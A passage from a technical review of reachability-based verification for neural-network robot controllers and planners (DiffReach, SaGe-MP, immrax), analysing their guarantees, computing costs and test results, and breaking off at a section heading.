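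The continuous-time comparison was with *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024). This tool doubles the equations of motion so that one copy tracks a lower limit for each state variable and the other an upper limit. Together the limits form a box, and each limit moves at the fastest outward rate possible on its face of the box. A single simulation of the doubled system then bounds every trajectory. The theorem behind this bound assumes an exact solution of the doubled equations, whereas the software uses ordinary numerical solvers. Harapanahalli and colleagues also state that the software does not bound rounding errors.

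On a quadrotor, immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach but returned infinite sets in up to 95% of cases, because the limits grew until the numbers overflowed. Its finite sets were also much looser, even after Shen and Chou divided each starting set into 64 parts. These results have more to do with the quadrotor than with immrax in general. On a four-state vehicle with a neural controller, Harapanahalli and colleagues proved that the vehicle avoids an obstacle, and their tool could process 1,296 parts of a small starting set in 0.2 seconds. Shen and Chou's comparison also omits POLAR-Express and CROWN-Reach, whose methods are closer to DiffReach's, so it doesn't show how much tighter DiffReach is than the best alternatives.

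The largest test had six quadrotors, 72 state variables and a spring-like force that pulled each quadrotor towards the centre of the group. The starting positions and velocities were uncertain by 0.05. The test covered only two seconds of flight, in 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. DiffReach took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor. In the position coordinates, its sets were on average 1.37 times as large as the range of 100,000 simulated trajectories. Simulation can miss extreme trajectories, so the true excess may be smaller.

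A planar arm with ten joints was harder to bound, although it has only 40 state variables, so the number of variables is evidently a poor guide to how tight the bounds will be. Over one second, the computed range of the hand's position was 1.75 times the simulated range in one direction and 1.96 times in the other. Dividing the starting set into 512 parts reduced these ratios to 1.53 and 1.44 and raised the computing time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds.

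Long horizons remain the main weakness. Shen and Chou extended a quadrotor test with a neural controller to five times its original length and compared the volume of the computed sets with the volume that simulated trajectories covered:

| Median volume ratio | Original horizon | 2 times | 3 times | 4 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete-time learned model | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
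| Continuous-time controller | 1.86 | 2.16 | 3.83 | 3.87 | 18.6 |
| Continuous-time controller, 8 parts | 1.92 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 3.04 | 6.2 |

Dividing the range of roll, pitch and yaw angles into eight parts cut the final ratio from 18.6 to 6.2 and the share of cases with infinite sets from 42% to 24%. The second result matters more, because an infinite set gives no guarantee and the ratios leave those cases out. At twice the original horizon, dividing the set seems to make the ratio worse because some difficult cases that used to be infinite are now included.

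Volume ratios also exaggerate looseness in high dimensions. If the volume covers all 12 state variables, a ratio of 18.6 corresponds to a box about 28% too wide in each. If it covers only the three position coordinates, the same ratio corresponds to a box 2.65 times as wide as it should be in each. The discrete-time model has only three state variables, so its low ratios are not directly comparable with the controller's.

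### Penalising wide sets in training

DiffReach consists of differentiable operations, so a training program can calculate how each network weight affects the width of the final reachable set. Wang, Wang and colleagues had to estimate this from repeated runs of their verifier. Shen and Chou add a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For $M$ example trajectories with computed boxes $\hat X_t^m$,

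$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{t}\sum_{j} \text{width}\big(\hat X^m_{t,j}\big)\Big)$$

The inner sum adds the widths of all state variables $j$ at all steps $t$. It is used instead of the product of widths, which would give the volume, because the product can vary by many orders of magnitude and make gradients erratic. The logarithm limits the influence of very wide sets for the same reason. For a controller, the task loss compares both the control inputs and the resulting states with those of an existing controller, so this method needs example control inputs, which SaGe-MP's training does not.

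At the start of training, the sets can be so wide over a long horizon that the penalty gives no useful direction. Shen and Chou therefore use a curriculum that starts with a single step and gradually lengthens the horizon, while shrinking the uncertainty in the starting state to its intended value.

Harapanahalli and colleagues had already used set width in this way to design a simpler controller, which swings up a pendulum despite a 2% uncertainty in the motor's torque. Their optimiser chose a sequence of torques and two feedback gains. It penalised the squared width of the reachable set and constrained the pendulum to arrive within 5 degrees of upright. It finished in 2.6 seconds after 148 seconds of setup. The solution met the constraints only to a tolerance of about 0.0001, so a strict proof would need a final check with a small margin.

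Shen and Chou tested their trained networks on 1,000 random starting sets, for a quadrotor and for a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped object. The penalty made the reachable sets much tighter in all five comparisons. They describe the loss of prediction and tracking accuracy as "only slight degradation". They plot the errors but do not summarise the loss as a number, so an engineer with a strict accuracy requirement would have to measure it again.

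If a controller's reachable sets shrink, either the controller corrects errors better or the verifier can bound it more tightly, and both are useful. A learned model of the robot can also produce narrow sets by understating how quickly small differences grow in reality. The prediction loss discourages this, and Shen and Chou compare the sets with simulations of the true dynamics, but a larger penalty weight $\lambda$ would increase the risk. Any guarantee for such a model still depends on a bound on its errors.

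### Reachable sets in an online planner

The planner is a form of model predictive control that carries out only the first few actions of each plan before it plans again. At each replanning step it samples many action sequences, predicts the result of each with a learned discrete-time model, and computes the reachable sets from a box around the current state. It then gives each sequence the score

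$$\sum_{t} c(\hat x_t, u_t) \;+\; C\,\max\big(0,\,-G(\hat R_t)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the task cost, such as distance to the goal, $G$ is negative when the reachable sets violate a constraint or grow too large, and $C$ sets the strength of the penalty. The planner selects a low-scoring sequence and can then improve it by gradient descent. A neural tracking controller follows the resulting actions and predicted states, as in SaGe-MP.

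On a physical Kuka robot arm that pushed the T-shaped object, the planner ran about 10 times per second, or 5 times with gradient refinement. Shen and Chou describe this hardware test as qualitative. It shows that reachability calculations can run fast enough for a slow manipulation task, but it doesn't measure how often the robot succeeds.

In simulation they compared three versions: the full planner with penalty-trained networks, an ordinary planner with the same networks, and an ordinary planner with ordinarily trained networks. All three did about equally well with small disturbances. With large ones, the full planner had the highest success rates, and the ordinary planner with ordinarily trained networks did much worse, especially on the quadrotor. In one failed pushing run, the ordinary planner placed the pusher so close to the object that the pusher touched it by accident and could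 not recover. The full planner's sets include accidental contact if the uncertainty box is large enough, so its penalty favours a wider approach.

### What the planner guarantees

The planner can select an unsafe plan because its score only penalizes constraint violations. As a hypothetical example, suppose $C = 100$ and a plan's reachable set violates a constraint by 0.02, so the penalty is 2. If the safe detour adds 3 to the task cost, the unsafe plan scores better. A larger $C$ makes this less likely, but if every sampled sequence is unsafe, the planner still returns one of them.

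If $G$ is non-negative for every reachable set of a plan, that plan satisfies the constraints under the model. The program could therefore use the existing calculation as a strict test, rejecting any plan that fails and falling back on a safe manoeuvre when none passes. *Reachability-based Trajectory Design*, an earlier approach, uses reachable sets more strictly. While planning, *Safe, Aggressive Quadrotor Flight via Reachability-based Trajectory Design* intersects the obstacles with reachable sets that include both the tracking error and the quadrotor's body. In 500 random simulated environments, the quadrotor flew at up to 5 m/s without a crash.

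Even a plan that passes the strict test lacks a guarantee for the whole system. The planner uses DiffReach's discrete-time calculation, so its sets don't cover the motion between steps. The flowpipes apply to the tracking controller. For the quadrotor, the planning model contains only the three position coordinates, so a hovering quadrotor and one moving fast through the same point have the same state. A proof for the whole system would have to show that the controller keeps the 12-state quadrotor within the planner's uncertainty box around the planned positions, which Shen and Chou do not prove.

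When a robot replans as it moves, a series of plans that are each safe can still lead to a crash. Consider a robot that moves at 2 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and is 1.8 metres from a wall that blocks its way. A one-second plan that brakes throughout is safe, since it takes the robot 1.5 metres forward and ends 0.3 metres from the wall. But the robot is still moving at 1 m/s and needs another 0.5 metres to stop, so no safe plan exists at the next replanning step.

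A longer horizon would catch this case, but the robot may still get trapped just beyond it. The standard solution is to require each plan to end in a set where the robot can stay safe, and to have the robot finish its old plan if it finds no new one. This follows the same induction as the shielding of Kim and colleagues. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* describes robust control invariant sets, where some control action at every sampling instant keeps the system inside the set. For the robot by the wall, the states in which it has stopped clear of all obstacles form such a set, provided its brakes can hold it there. DiffReach's box of uncertainty around the starting state would not be enough for this argument if new disturbances can arrive before the old plan ends.

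This argument proves safety but not arrival. A planner could send the robot toward the left side of a table, then switch to the right side and send it back, with a valid proof for every plan. One way to prevent this is to keep a certified plan that reaches the goal and replace it only with one that arrives sooner by at least a fixed amount. The robot can then change plans only a finite number of times before it follows one to the end. DiffReach's planner has no such rule. SaGe-MP uses one reference for all $K$ steps, so it can prove arrival, but the robot cannot respond if an obstacle moves.

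## From one plan to a whole set of starting states

A SaGe-MP proof covers one reference and one box of starting states around the reference's first point. For the planar quadcopter, Nath and colleagues certified starting positions in a square only 0.3 metres wide, in a 5 by 5 metre workspace. When they tried to bring a large starting set onto a single reference, the computed reachable sets grew without limit.

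### Why one reference is not enough

Loose bounds are part of the problem. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) notes that how loose they are depends strongly on the size of the starting set. In the earlier numerical example with a squared error term, a slightly wider starting set made the computed sets grow without limit. Splitting the starting set can prevent this without a new reference, though Everett and colleagues note that splitting helps most when the set is large but has few dimensions.

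Tighter bounds do not help if the robot would actually crash. Suppose the reference passes a table on the left and the robot starts to the right of it. The tracking controller receives only the differences between the reference and the robot's state, so it steers towards the reference and into the table. Even the exact reachable set would overlap the table. A reference also fixes the timing, because point $p_k$ is the target for step $k$. A robot that starts three metres behind may have to exceed its speed limit to arrive by step $K$.

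The shape of the starting set can also make verification difficult. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) analyses a neural version of ACAS Xu, a system that steers an aircraft away from an approaching one. The approaching aircraft can start anywhere on a circle around the aircraft being steered. Any box that contains this circle also contains its centre, where the two aircraft have already collided, so safety cannot be proved from that box.

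### A certified plan for each cell

For large starting sets, Nath and colleagues divide the set into a grid of cells and have the planner generate a reference from the centre of each cell. The verifier then computes the reachable sets from the whole cell and checks that they stay safe and end in the goal set. The certified starting set is the union of the cells that pass. At run time, the robot measures its state, looks up the cell that contains it and tracks the reference for that cell.

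This reverses the order of two quantifiers. Write $\text{RA}(x_1,\tau)$ for the statement that a robot which starts at $x_1$ and tracks $\tau$ stays in $S$ and ends in $X_G$, whatever the disturbances in $W$. One plan for all starts means

$$\exists\,\tau\ \ \forall\, x_1 \in X_I:\ \text{RA}(x_1,\tau)$$

whereas a certified plan for each start, from a stored collection $\mathcal C$, means

$$\forall\, x_1 \in X_I\ \ \exists\,\tau \in \mathcal C:\ \text{RA}(x_1,\tau)$$

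The weaker statement can hold when the stronger one fails. In the table example, robots on the left can have one reference and robots on the right another. The robot then has to know which cell it is in. If its position estimate can be off by 2 centimetres, a robot near a boundary may look up the neighbouring cell's reference. One way to allow for this error is to verify each cell with an extra 2 centimetres on every side.

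To tighten the bounds, Nath and colleagues also split the planar quadcopter's starting sets into 4 parts with the analytical equations of motion and 25 with the learned model, but those parts share a reference. Every part must pass, and the robot never has to determine which part it started in.

They demonstrated the grid on the planar quadcopter with a neural ODE planner. Some cells passed, and others failed because their reachable sets overlapped an obstacle. Because these sets are over-approximations, a failed cell may contain only safe starting states. It may also need a different route. A diffusion planner can draw another route from the same start, but a neural ODE always returns the same one, so the program would have to plan from another point in the cell.

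A picture of coloured squares makes the certified starting set look larger than it is. In the planar-quadcopter starting sets that Nath and colleagues list, only the two position coordinates vary. The tilt, the two velocities and the spin rate are fixed. If the velocities are fixed at zero, a quadcopter drifting at one centimetre per second is outside the set, even in the middle of a certified square.

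### Rechecking against new obstacles

Only the planner takes the obstacles into account, and its reference is fixed before the verifier runs. The robot's equations of motion and its controller do not depend on the obstacles, so if an obstacle moves, the stored reachable sets remain valid and the verifier only has to repeat the comparison with the obstacles. For the planar quadcopter, this comparison took 0.122 seconds, while Nath and colleagues needed 123 seconds on average to compute the reachable sets for one reference.

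The recheck can withdraw a certificate, and it can restore one if the program has kept the reachable sets of failed cells. It cannot find a way around the new obstacle, because the references were made for the old obstacle arrangement. If an obstacle keeps moving, the program has to compare $\hat R_k$ with every position the obstacle could occupy at step $k$.

The check can also be repeated during the flight, using the sets for the remaining steps. But if it fails at step 40, the quadcopter is moving and probably tilted, and the grid may contain no reference that starts from such a state.

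### The cost of a grid

At 123 seconds per cell, a grid with ten cells along each of the two position coordinates has 100 cells and takes about 3.4 hours. Dividing all six of the quadcopter's state variables the same way gives a million cells, which would take about 3.9 years on one machine. For the 12-state quadcopter, one reference took 2,153 seconds, so a grid with ten cells per variable would take about 68 million years. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that grids work best in low dimensions.

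Newer software processes each cell much faster. In one test by Shen and Chou, splitting a starting set into eight boxes cut the volume of the reachable sets from 91.94 to 27.56, while the computing time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Their tool DiffReach needed 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. At that speed, a million cells would take about 39 hours, and the full grid in twelve dimensions would still take more than 4,000 years. The comparison with SaGe-MP favors DiffReach, because its quadrotor flew for only two seconds, compared with five for SaGe-MP's.

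In the ACAS Xu analysis, both speeds were fixed, so the starting states differed only in the other aircraft's position on the circle and its heading. The grid had 629 arcs and 316 headings, or 198,764 cells. When the program could not prove a cell safe, it halved the cell along three coordinates and tried the eight pieces, with at most two rounds of splitting. After 12 days on 24 processor cores, it had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. Coverage was lowest, at about 75%, when the other aircraft approached from the left or right.

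Symmetry can remove dimensions from the grid. Majumdar and Tedrake (2016), in *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, precompute funnels, which are tubes around reference trajectories, each with a controller that keeps the robot inside. A quadrotor's dynamics do not depend on its position, so a funnel shifted sideways is still valid, and one calculation covers infinitely many starting positions.

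The same argument applies to SaGe-MP when the equations of motion do not contain the position. Its controller receives only differences between the reference and the state, so if the reference and the starting box move one metre to the right, so do all the reachable sets. The program only has to repeat the checks against obstacles and the goal. A fixed goal limits the shift, because the end of the reference moves too. If the last reachable set fits inside the goal set with 0.2 metres to spare, the program can shift the plan by at most 0.2 metres. Majumdar and Tedrake could shift funnels freely because their vehicles only had to keep moving forward without a collision.

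### Splitting only where it helps

An adaptive method starts with large cells and divides only those that fail. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two causes of failure. A mixed cell contains both good and bad starting states, so no bound can certify the whole cell. In a loose cell, all the states have the same outcome, but the computed sets are too wide to prove it.

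Their method simulates 1,000 runs and fits a statistical model that predicts, for any starting state, the margin by which the run will meet or miss the specification. If the predicted margin changes sign within a failed cell, the program treats the cell as mixed and cuts it along the dimension in which the prediction varies most. Otherwise, it treats the cell as loose and tries halving it along each dimension in turn, simulating one run from the centre of each half. It then chooses the dimension for which the controller's actions differ most between the two runs. Wrong predictions waste time but cannot produce a false proof, because the program still bases every verdict on a reachable set.

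One test used a cart that balances a pole using camera images. With 800 seconds of computing time, halving every dimension left 21.88% of the four-dimensional starting set undecided, and the new rule left 8.18%. The decided part includes cells in which the controller provably fails, so the safe share may be smaller than 91.82%. The proofs also apply to a learned model of the camera, not the camera itself.

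SaGe-MP can change the reference when a cell fails verification, which Geng and colleagues cannot do because their controller is fixed. A cell may be mixed for one reference and entirely safe for another. A few simulated runs from the corners of a failed cell could guide the next step. If any run crashes, the reference is wrong for at least part of the cell, and the program should draw a new reference or split the cell. If none crashes, loose bounds are the likelier cause, and the program should split the cell but keep the reference. Splitting inside the verifier, as in the CLIPPER tool of Akinwande and colleagues, can help only when loose bounds caused the failure.

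Cells can also be split partway through the motion. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) does this where the sets stop shrinking fast enough. On a simple two-dimensional system, this produced a final set with an area of 0.0075 in 0.83 seconds, while a uniform split with the same underlying method produced one with an area of 0.0090 in 1.47 seconds. This is a useful improvement, but grids already work well in two dimensions.

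Working backwards from the goal removes the need to guess a cell size. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) first computes a box that contains every state from which the robot could enter the target set in one step. It then searches this box for the largest region whose over-approximated next states all lie in the target. Every state in that region provably reaches the target, so the region can serve as the target for the step before. With a fixed reference, the same procedure would return a certified starting set directly. The search is the difficult part, because a region that is too small at one step leaves an even smaller target for the step before.

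### A library of certified references

A grid stores one route per cell, which is enough for safety but discards the planner's other routes. To keep some of them, Nath and colleagues store several references for the same starting set. Their program builds this library before the robot moves:

1. It draws a reference from the planner.
2. It discards the reference if any of its points is unsafe or its last point is outside the goal set.
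3. It computes the reachable sets for a robot that tracks the reference from anywhere in $X_I$.
4. If these sets stay safe and end in the goal set, it stores them with the reference. Otherwise it discards the reference.
5. It repeats this until the library has $C$ entries.

The check in step 2 takes almost no time and avoids many slow reachability calculations. But it also discards some usable references, such as one that clips the corner of an obstacle even though the robot tracking it would not. The loop needs a limit on the number of draws, because it never ends if the planner produces too few references that pass.

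At run time the planner proposes a new reference $\tau^{\text{samp}}$ from the robot's current state. The robot does not follow it. Instead, the program finds the stored reference $\tau^i$ with the smallest sum of squared distances

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\|\tau^i_k - \tau^{\text{samp}}_k\big\|_2^2$$

and the robot tracks that one. If the planner proposes to pass the table on the left and the library contains similar routes on both sides, the robot will normally go left.

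The robot can still pass an obstacle on the opposite side from the proposal, because the distance does not account for obstacles. Suppose the proposal passes a thin pole 0.3 metres to its left, and the stored references pass it 1.2 metres to the left and 0.4 metres to the right. The right-hand reference is closer to the proposal, at 0.7 metres rather than 0.9. The robot remains safe, but it takes the route that the planner did not choose. The formula also compares points at the same step, so a proposal that follows a stored route with a two-second delay may be measured as far from it.

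The safety proof applies only if the current state lies in the certified starting set of the chosen reference. The published run-time algorithm does not test this. When all entries share the same $X_I$, one test at the beginning is enough. But Nath and colleagues also describe libraries in which each reference has its own starting set $X_I^i$, and in their test of several routes they require only that the state lie in the union of these sets. The nearest reference may then belong to a set that does not contain the robot. The remedy is to discard all entries that do not apply before measuring any distances:

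$$i^* = \arg\min_{i\,:\; x_1 \in X_I^i}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\|\tau^i_k - \tau^{\text{samp}}_k\big\|_2^2$$

Majumdar and Tedrake's run-time algorithm accepts a funnel only if the funnel is clear of all obstacles reported so far and the robot's current state lies in the funnel's inlet, the set of states where the funnel begins.

### How closely the library imitates the planner

Nath and colleagues prove that a large enough library probably contains a close match for the planner's proposal, a property they call minimal invasiveness. The theorem compares the motion that would result from tracking the proposal with the motion that results from tracking the nearest stored reference, both from the same starting state. The aim is for the two motions to differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

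The theorem assumes that there is no disturbance and that the resulting motion $\Gamma(x_1,\tau)$ is Lipschitz continuous in the reference. This means that there is a constant $L$ with

$$\|\Gamma(x_1,\tau)-\Gamma(x_1,\tau')\| \le L\,\|\tau-\tau'\|$$

If two references differ by at most $\delta = \varepsilon/L$, the resulting motions differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $p$ be the probability that one draw from the planner falls within $\delta$ of the proposal, and assume that every reference this close passes the safety check. After $C$ independent draws,

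$$\Pr[\text{difference} \le \varepsilon] \;\ge\; 1-(1-p)^C \;\ge\; 1-e^{-pC}$$

A single draw misses the neighbourhood of the proposal with probability $1-p$, so all $C$ draws miss it with probability $(1-p)^C$. This is at most $e^{-pC}$, because $1-p \le e^{-p}$. If at least one draw lands in the neighbourhood, that draw passes the check and enters the library. The nearest stored reference is then within $\delta$ of the proposal, so by the Lipschitz condition the motions are within $L\delta = \varepsilon$ of each other.

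To make the probability of a close match at least $1-\alpha$, it is enough to take

$$C \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound is 4.605/0.05 = 92.1, so it requires 93 draws. The sharper expression $(1-p)^C$ would require 90. If every draw needed a 123-second reachability calculation, the library would take 3.2 hours to build.

The remaining 1% is the probability that the library has no close match for this proposal. In that case the robot follows a different route that is also certified, so the 1% is not a risk of collision. Safety depends only on the reachable sets, not on the number of entries in the library. The theorem does not cover unsafe proposals, which the library is supposed to replace.

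The bound depends on $p$ and $L$, and Nath and colleagues give neither value. A sensitive system has a large $L$, which shrinks the neighbourhood and therefore $p$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 10 centimetres and $L$ is 10. A stored reference then has to stay within 1 centimetre of the proposal at all 100 steps. If that reduces $p$ from 0.05 to 0.0005, the bound rises to 9,211 draws, or up to 13 days of computing. The value of $p$ also differs between proposals. A route that the planner takes only once in a hundred draws has a $p$ of at most 0.01 and needs at least 461 draws, so a small library is most likely to miss rare routes.

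It is reasonable to assume independent draws for a diffusion planner that samples repeatedly for one task, but a neural ODE with a fixed start produces the same draw every time. The planner and its inputs must also stay the same at run time, because a new instruction or a different picture of the room changes the distribution of proposals, and the library may then contain nothing similar to them.

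The assumption of no disturbance is easier to relax. If $L$ holds for every disturbance sequence in $W$, the same proof applies when the two motions are subject to the same disturbance sequence. The reach-avoid proofs for the stored references already allow for disturbances and do not depend on this theorem.

Two details of the published proof need repair. The proof measures the neighbourhood by the largest difference in any single coordinate, but the run-time algorithm selects the nearest reference by the sum of squares. With six state variables and 100 steps, the selected reference could be up to $\sqrt{600}$ (about 24) times $\delta$ away in the first measure. Using the sum-of-squares distance for both solves this but makes $p$ smaller. The proof also assumes that a reference with safe reachable sets always enters the library, although step 2 of the program may have discarded it. Defining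 $p$ as the probability that a draw is close to the proposal and passes every check fixes this, and it also removes the need for every reference in the neighbourhood to pass.

The symbol $C$ also has two meanings. In the theorem it counts draws, and in the program it counts accepted entries. A program that waits for 93 entries makes at least 93 draws, so the bound still holds, but it may make far more draws than the theorem requires. *Sampling-based Certified Planning with Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) reports a strict acceptance test that kept only 47 of 222 seeds. Its planner grows a region from each seed and covers a robot's collision-free configurations with these overlapping regions. At that rate, 93 draws would leave only about 20 entries, so collecting 93 entries would take about 440 draws.

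In Nath and colleagues' quadcopter test, two stored references were enough to imitate the diffusion planner well, and the error fell further as the library grew to five. From the starting set they chose, the planner passes either above or below the obstacle, so two references could cover both routes. A cluttered room with a dozen routes would be a harder test.

### States without a certified reference

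Some starting states will have no certified reference, and they tend to be in difficult places. In the library of overlapping regions, the strict test kept only 3 of the 22 seeds at grasping positions next to a shelf, where a robot taking things from the shelf needs them. In a smaller test with two joints, regions with a full mathematical proof covered 33% of the free space, compared with 83% for regions that passed only a statistical test. A certified share of 90% therefore means a 90% chance of having a plan only if the robot is equally likely to start anywhere.

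The run-time algorithm of SaGe-MP has no branch for the case where no reference applies, so it returns the nearest one anyway. A wheeled robot standing by the door can stay there while the program draws and verifies new references, which takes a minute or two each. Waiting is safe as long as nothing is about to hit the robot.

A moving robot needs a fallback it can use immediately. Majumdar and Tedrake assume it has a failsafe manoeuvre, such as stopping for a ground vehicle or hovering for a quadrotor, and require a proof that the manoeuvre works from any state the robot may be in when it replans. Their program searches for a new funnel when the robot has completed the planned part of the current one, when a newly seen obstacle blocks it, or when the robot has left it. The robot should never leave the funnel if the disturbance bound is correct, so leaving it is also a warning that the bound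 is wrong. If no funnel in the library fits, the robot performs the failsafe manoeuvre.

The ACAS Xu analysis similarly proposes a monitor that switches to a more robust controller for starting states that have no proof. That controller then needs its own proof for those states, which are probably the hardest ones. Symbolic controllers, which choose inputs from a precomputed table, are one candidate for this backup.

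Another possibility is to steer the robot into a certified starting set. Two funnels can run in sequence if the end of one lies entirely inside the inlet of the next. For SaGe-MP the corresponding condition is

$$\hat R_K(X_I^i \mid \tau^i) \subseteq X_I^j$$

where the left side is the last reachable set for reference $\tau^i$. With $X_I^j$ in place of the goal set, a short reference could take the robot from an uncovered state to a covered one. The planar quadcopter's listed starting sets cannot satisfy this condition. They allow only one value for each velocity, and after a flight with disturbances the quadcopter has a range of possible velocities. The library would first need starting sets with some width in every state variable, which brings back the six-dimensional grid.

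## What the tests on simulated and physical robots measured

Nath and colleagues tested SaGe-MP on three robot models: the planar quadcopter, a quadcopter with twelve state variables, and a unicycle, which models a wheeled robot that drives forward and turns. Only the wheeled robot was also tested as a physical machine. Every test used a horizon of 100 steps, which is ten seconds of driving or five seconds of flight. They computed the reachable sets on a desktop computer with a single graphics card.

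### The certified cases

| Model | Planner | Time step | Start, each position coordinate | Disturbance bound | Time to compute sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, analytical equations | Neural ODE | 0.1 s | ±1.5 | 0.05 in position, 0.025 in one other variable | 100.78 s |
| Unicycle, learned model | Neural ODE | 0.1 s | ±1.5 | As above | 51.95 s |
| Unicycle, image-based plans | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.1 s | ±0.05 | 0.01 in position, 0.05 in heading | Not reported |
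| Planar quadcopter, analytical equations | Diffusion, flow matching, neural ODE | 0.05 s | ±0.15 m | 0.25 in velocities and spin rate | 123.21 s on average |
| Planar quadcopter, learned model | Neural ODE | 0.05 s | ±0.05 m | 0.01 in velocities and spin rate | 59.85 s on average |
| 12-state quadcopter | Diffusion | 0.05 s | ±0.1 m | 0.1 in velocities and rotation rates | 2,153.45 s |

Every starting set in the table varies only in position. The 12-state quadcopter starts in a cube 0.2 metres wide, with its three angles, three velocities and three rotation rates fixed. That cube fills about 0.006% of the 5 by 5 by 5 metre workspace. The unicycle tests fix the starting heading, so their proofs don't cover a robot that starts a few degrees off that heading. Disturbances give some of the initially fixed variables a range of values from the second step onwards, but only as wide as the disturbances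 can produce.

Nath and colleagues do not explain where $w_k$ enters the equations, so it is hard to tell how severe those disturbances are. If the program adds it to the state at every step, a bound of 0.25 on a velocity allows a push of 0.25 m/s every 0.05 seconds, which is an acceleration of 5 m/s², or about half of gravity. If the program adds it to the rate of change instead, the bound is 0.25 m/s², a fortieth of gravity. A proof against the stronger push would be impressive for a 16-neuron controller, but a proof against only the weaker one would be less so. The paper also doesn't list the goal sets, and proving that the robot arrives somewhere in a large region is a weaker result than proving that it arrives at a dock.

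The learned models took about half as long to verify as the analytical equations, even though the learned quadcopter needed 25 parts and the analytical one needed only 4. A likely reason is that the analytical equations contain sines, cosines and products, which take more work to relax than a small network's activation functions. But the learned quadcopter's problem was also easier, with a starting set a third as wide and a disturbance bound 25 times smaller. It still needed 25 parts, which suggests that its bounds were loose.

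Certifying one five-second reference trajectory for the 12-state quadcopter took 36 minutes of computation. At that rate, an engineer could build a small library of certified trajectories overnight, but a robot could not wait for a new certificate each time it replanned.

### Safety rates with and without tracking

Nath and colleagues measured how much the method improves on the planners by fixing one starting set for the planar quadcopter and drawing many references from it. They counted how often the quadcopter stayed safe when it executed a plan open loop (without feedback) and when it used the tracking controller.

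| Planner | References | Safe open loop | Safe with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 126 | 78.5% | 94.4% |
| Flow matching | 108 | 68.5% | 81.5% |

Tracking cut the number of failures from 27 to 7 for the diffusion planner and from 34 to 20 for flow matching. Neither gain is likely to be due to chance, but the success rates are imprecise. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of 89% to 97% for diffusion with tracking and 73% to 88% for flow matching with tracking. Nath and colleagues report only one trained planner of each kind, so the gap between the two planners may reflect how well each network happened to train.

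The open-loop figures are also ambiguous. A reference lists states, not control inputs, and Nath and colleagues do not explain how the quadcopter executed one without a controller. If they only checked whether the planned path was clear, the first column would measure plans and the second would measure flights, so the improvement would not compare two ways of flying.

The remaining failures are expected because the controller receives no information about obstacles. If the reference runs through an obstacle, better tracking makes a collision more likely. This problem was worst in the Gemini test, where only 8 of 50 tracked plans (16%) were safe. That result comes from one 2025 model and one prompt, and Gemini had a single attempt at each path, with no feedback about collisions.

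### The certified 100%

Nath and colleagues compare these rates with a certified safety rate of 100% for the diffusion, flow-matching and Gemini planners. The tracking rates are shares of plans, whereas the certified rate is the share of starting states for a plan that has already passed the check. Any plan that passes scores 100% by definition, so a planner that produced one passing plan in a thousand could have the same certified rate as one whose plans all passed.

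For Gemini, Nath and colleagues include a figure showing the references that hit an obstacle, those they discarded because the computed reachable sets overlapped one, and the certified references that remained. They do not report how many fell into each group. However, a certified reference is safe in every run, so the share of references that pass cannot exceed the share of runs that are safe, which was 16%. If the 50 trials are representative, each certified reference therefore takes more than six draws on average, and a library of five takes at least 31. The real numbers are probably higher, since loose reachable sets also rule out some safe references.

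A useful baseline would select plans by simulation, which takes less computation than proving them safe. A program would simulate each plan a few hundred times from random starting states, discard any plan that ever crashed, and let the robot track the rest. This would take a few seconds, and the observed safety rate would probably also come close to 100%. Simulation wouldn't prove the remaining plans safe, and it could easily miss a rare failure like the quadcopter's seven collisions. But without this baseline, readers can't tell how much of the increase from 94.4% to 100% comes from discarding bad plans, which simulation can also do, and how much comes from the proof.

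### The learned barrier function and the million simulations

Nath and colleagues also compared SaGe-MP with a learned control barrier function, a safety filter that overrode the controller's input whenever that input looked unsafe. With this filter, a simulated unicycle tracking a neural ODE reference stayed safe in only 46.4% of 1,000 runs.

The rate with the filter switched off would help explain such a low figure, but the paper doesn't report it. If the filter was overriding the certified tracking controller, and the robot was following the certified reference from the certified starting set, then every run would have been safe without the filter, and the filter caused all 536 failures. If the underlying controller was a different one, the test compares two controllers as well as two safety methods. Either way, the result is evidence against this particular filter, but only weak evidence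 against learned barrier functions in general. In a later unicycle test by the same group, a filter based on a learned value function kept 70% of 250 runs safe.

A million simulated quadcopter flights produced only seven collisions, while a single reachability calculation gave a set that overlapped the obstacle. The comparison was meant to show that random testing is inefficient, but only the collisions proved that the quadcopter could crash.

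The simulations may even have been faster than computing the reachable sets, which took about two minutes for the planar quadcopter. Shen and Chou simulated 100,000 trajectories of a 12-state quadrotor in 0.26 seconds on the same type of graphics card. At that rate, a million take less than three seconds. With a failure rate of seven in a million, about 430,000 runs give a 95% chance of finding at least one collision, and a search that follows gradients towards the obstacle would probably need far fewer.

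Reachability has the advantage in the opposite case, where the computed sets avoid the obstacle, because they then prove safety, which no number of collision-free simulations can do. A fairer test of the two methods would use a mix of safe and unsafe references and count how many each method settles in a given time.

The SaGe-MP tests did not compare the neural controller with linear feedback, which engineers have long used to track references. Linear feedback multiplies the tracking error by a fixed or time-varying matrix. It has no activation functions to relax, so the verifier would only have to handle the equations of motion. It might track sharp or infeasible references less well than the neural controller, but the tests don't show whether any such advantage justifies the looser bounds that come from relaxing the neural controller's activation functions.

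### Two tasks on a physical robot

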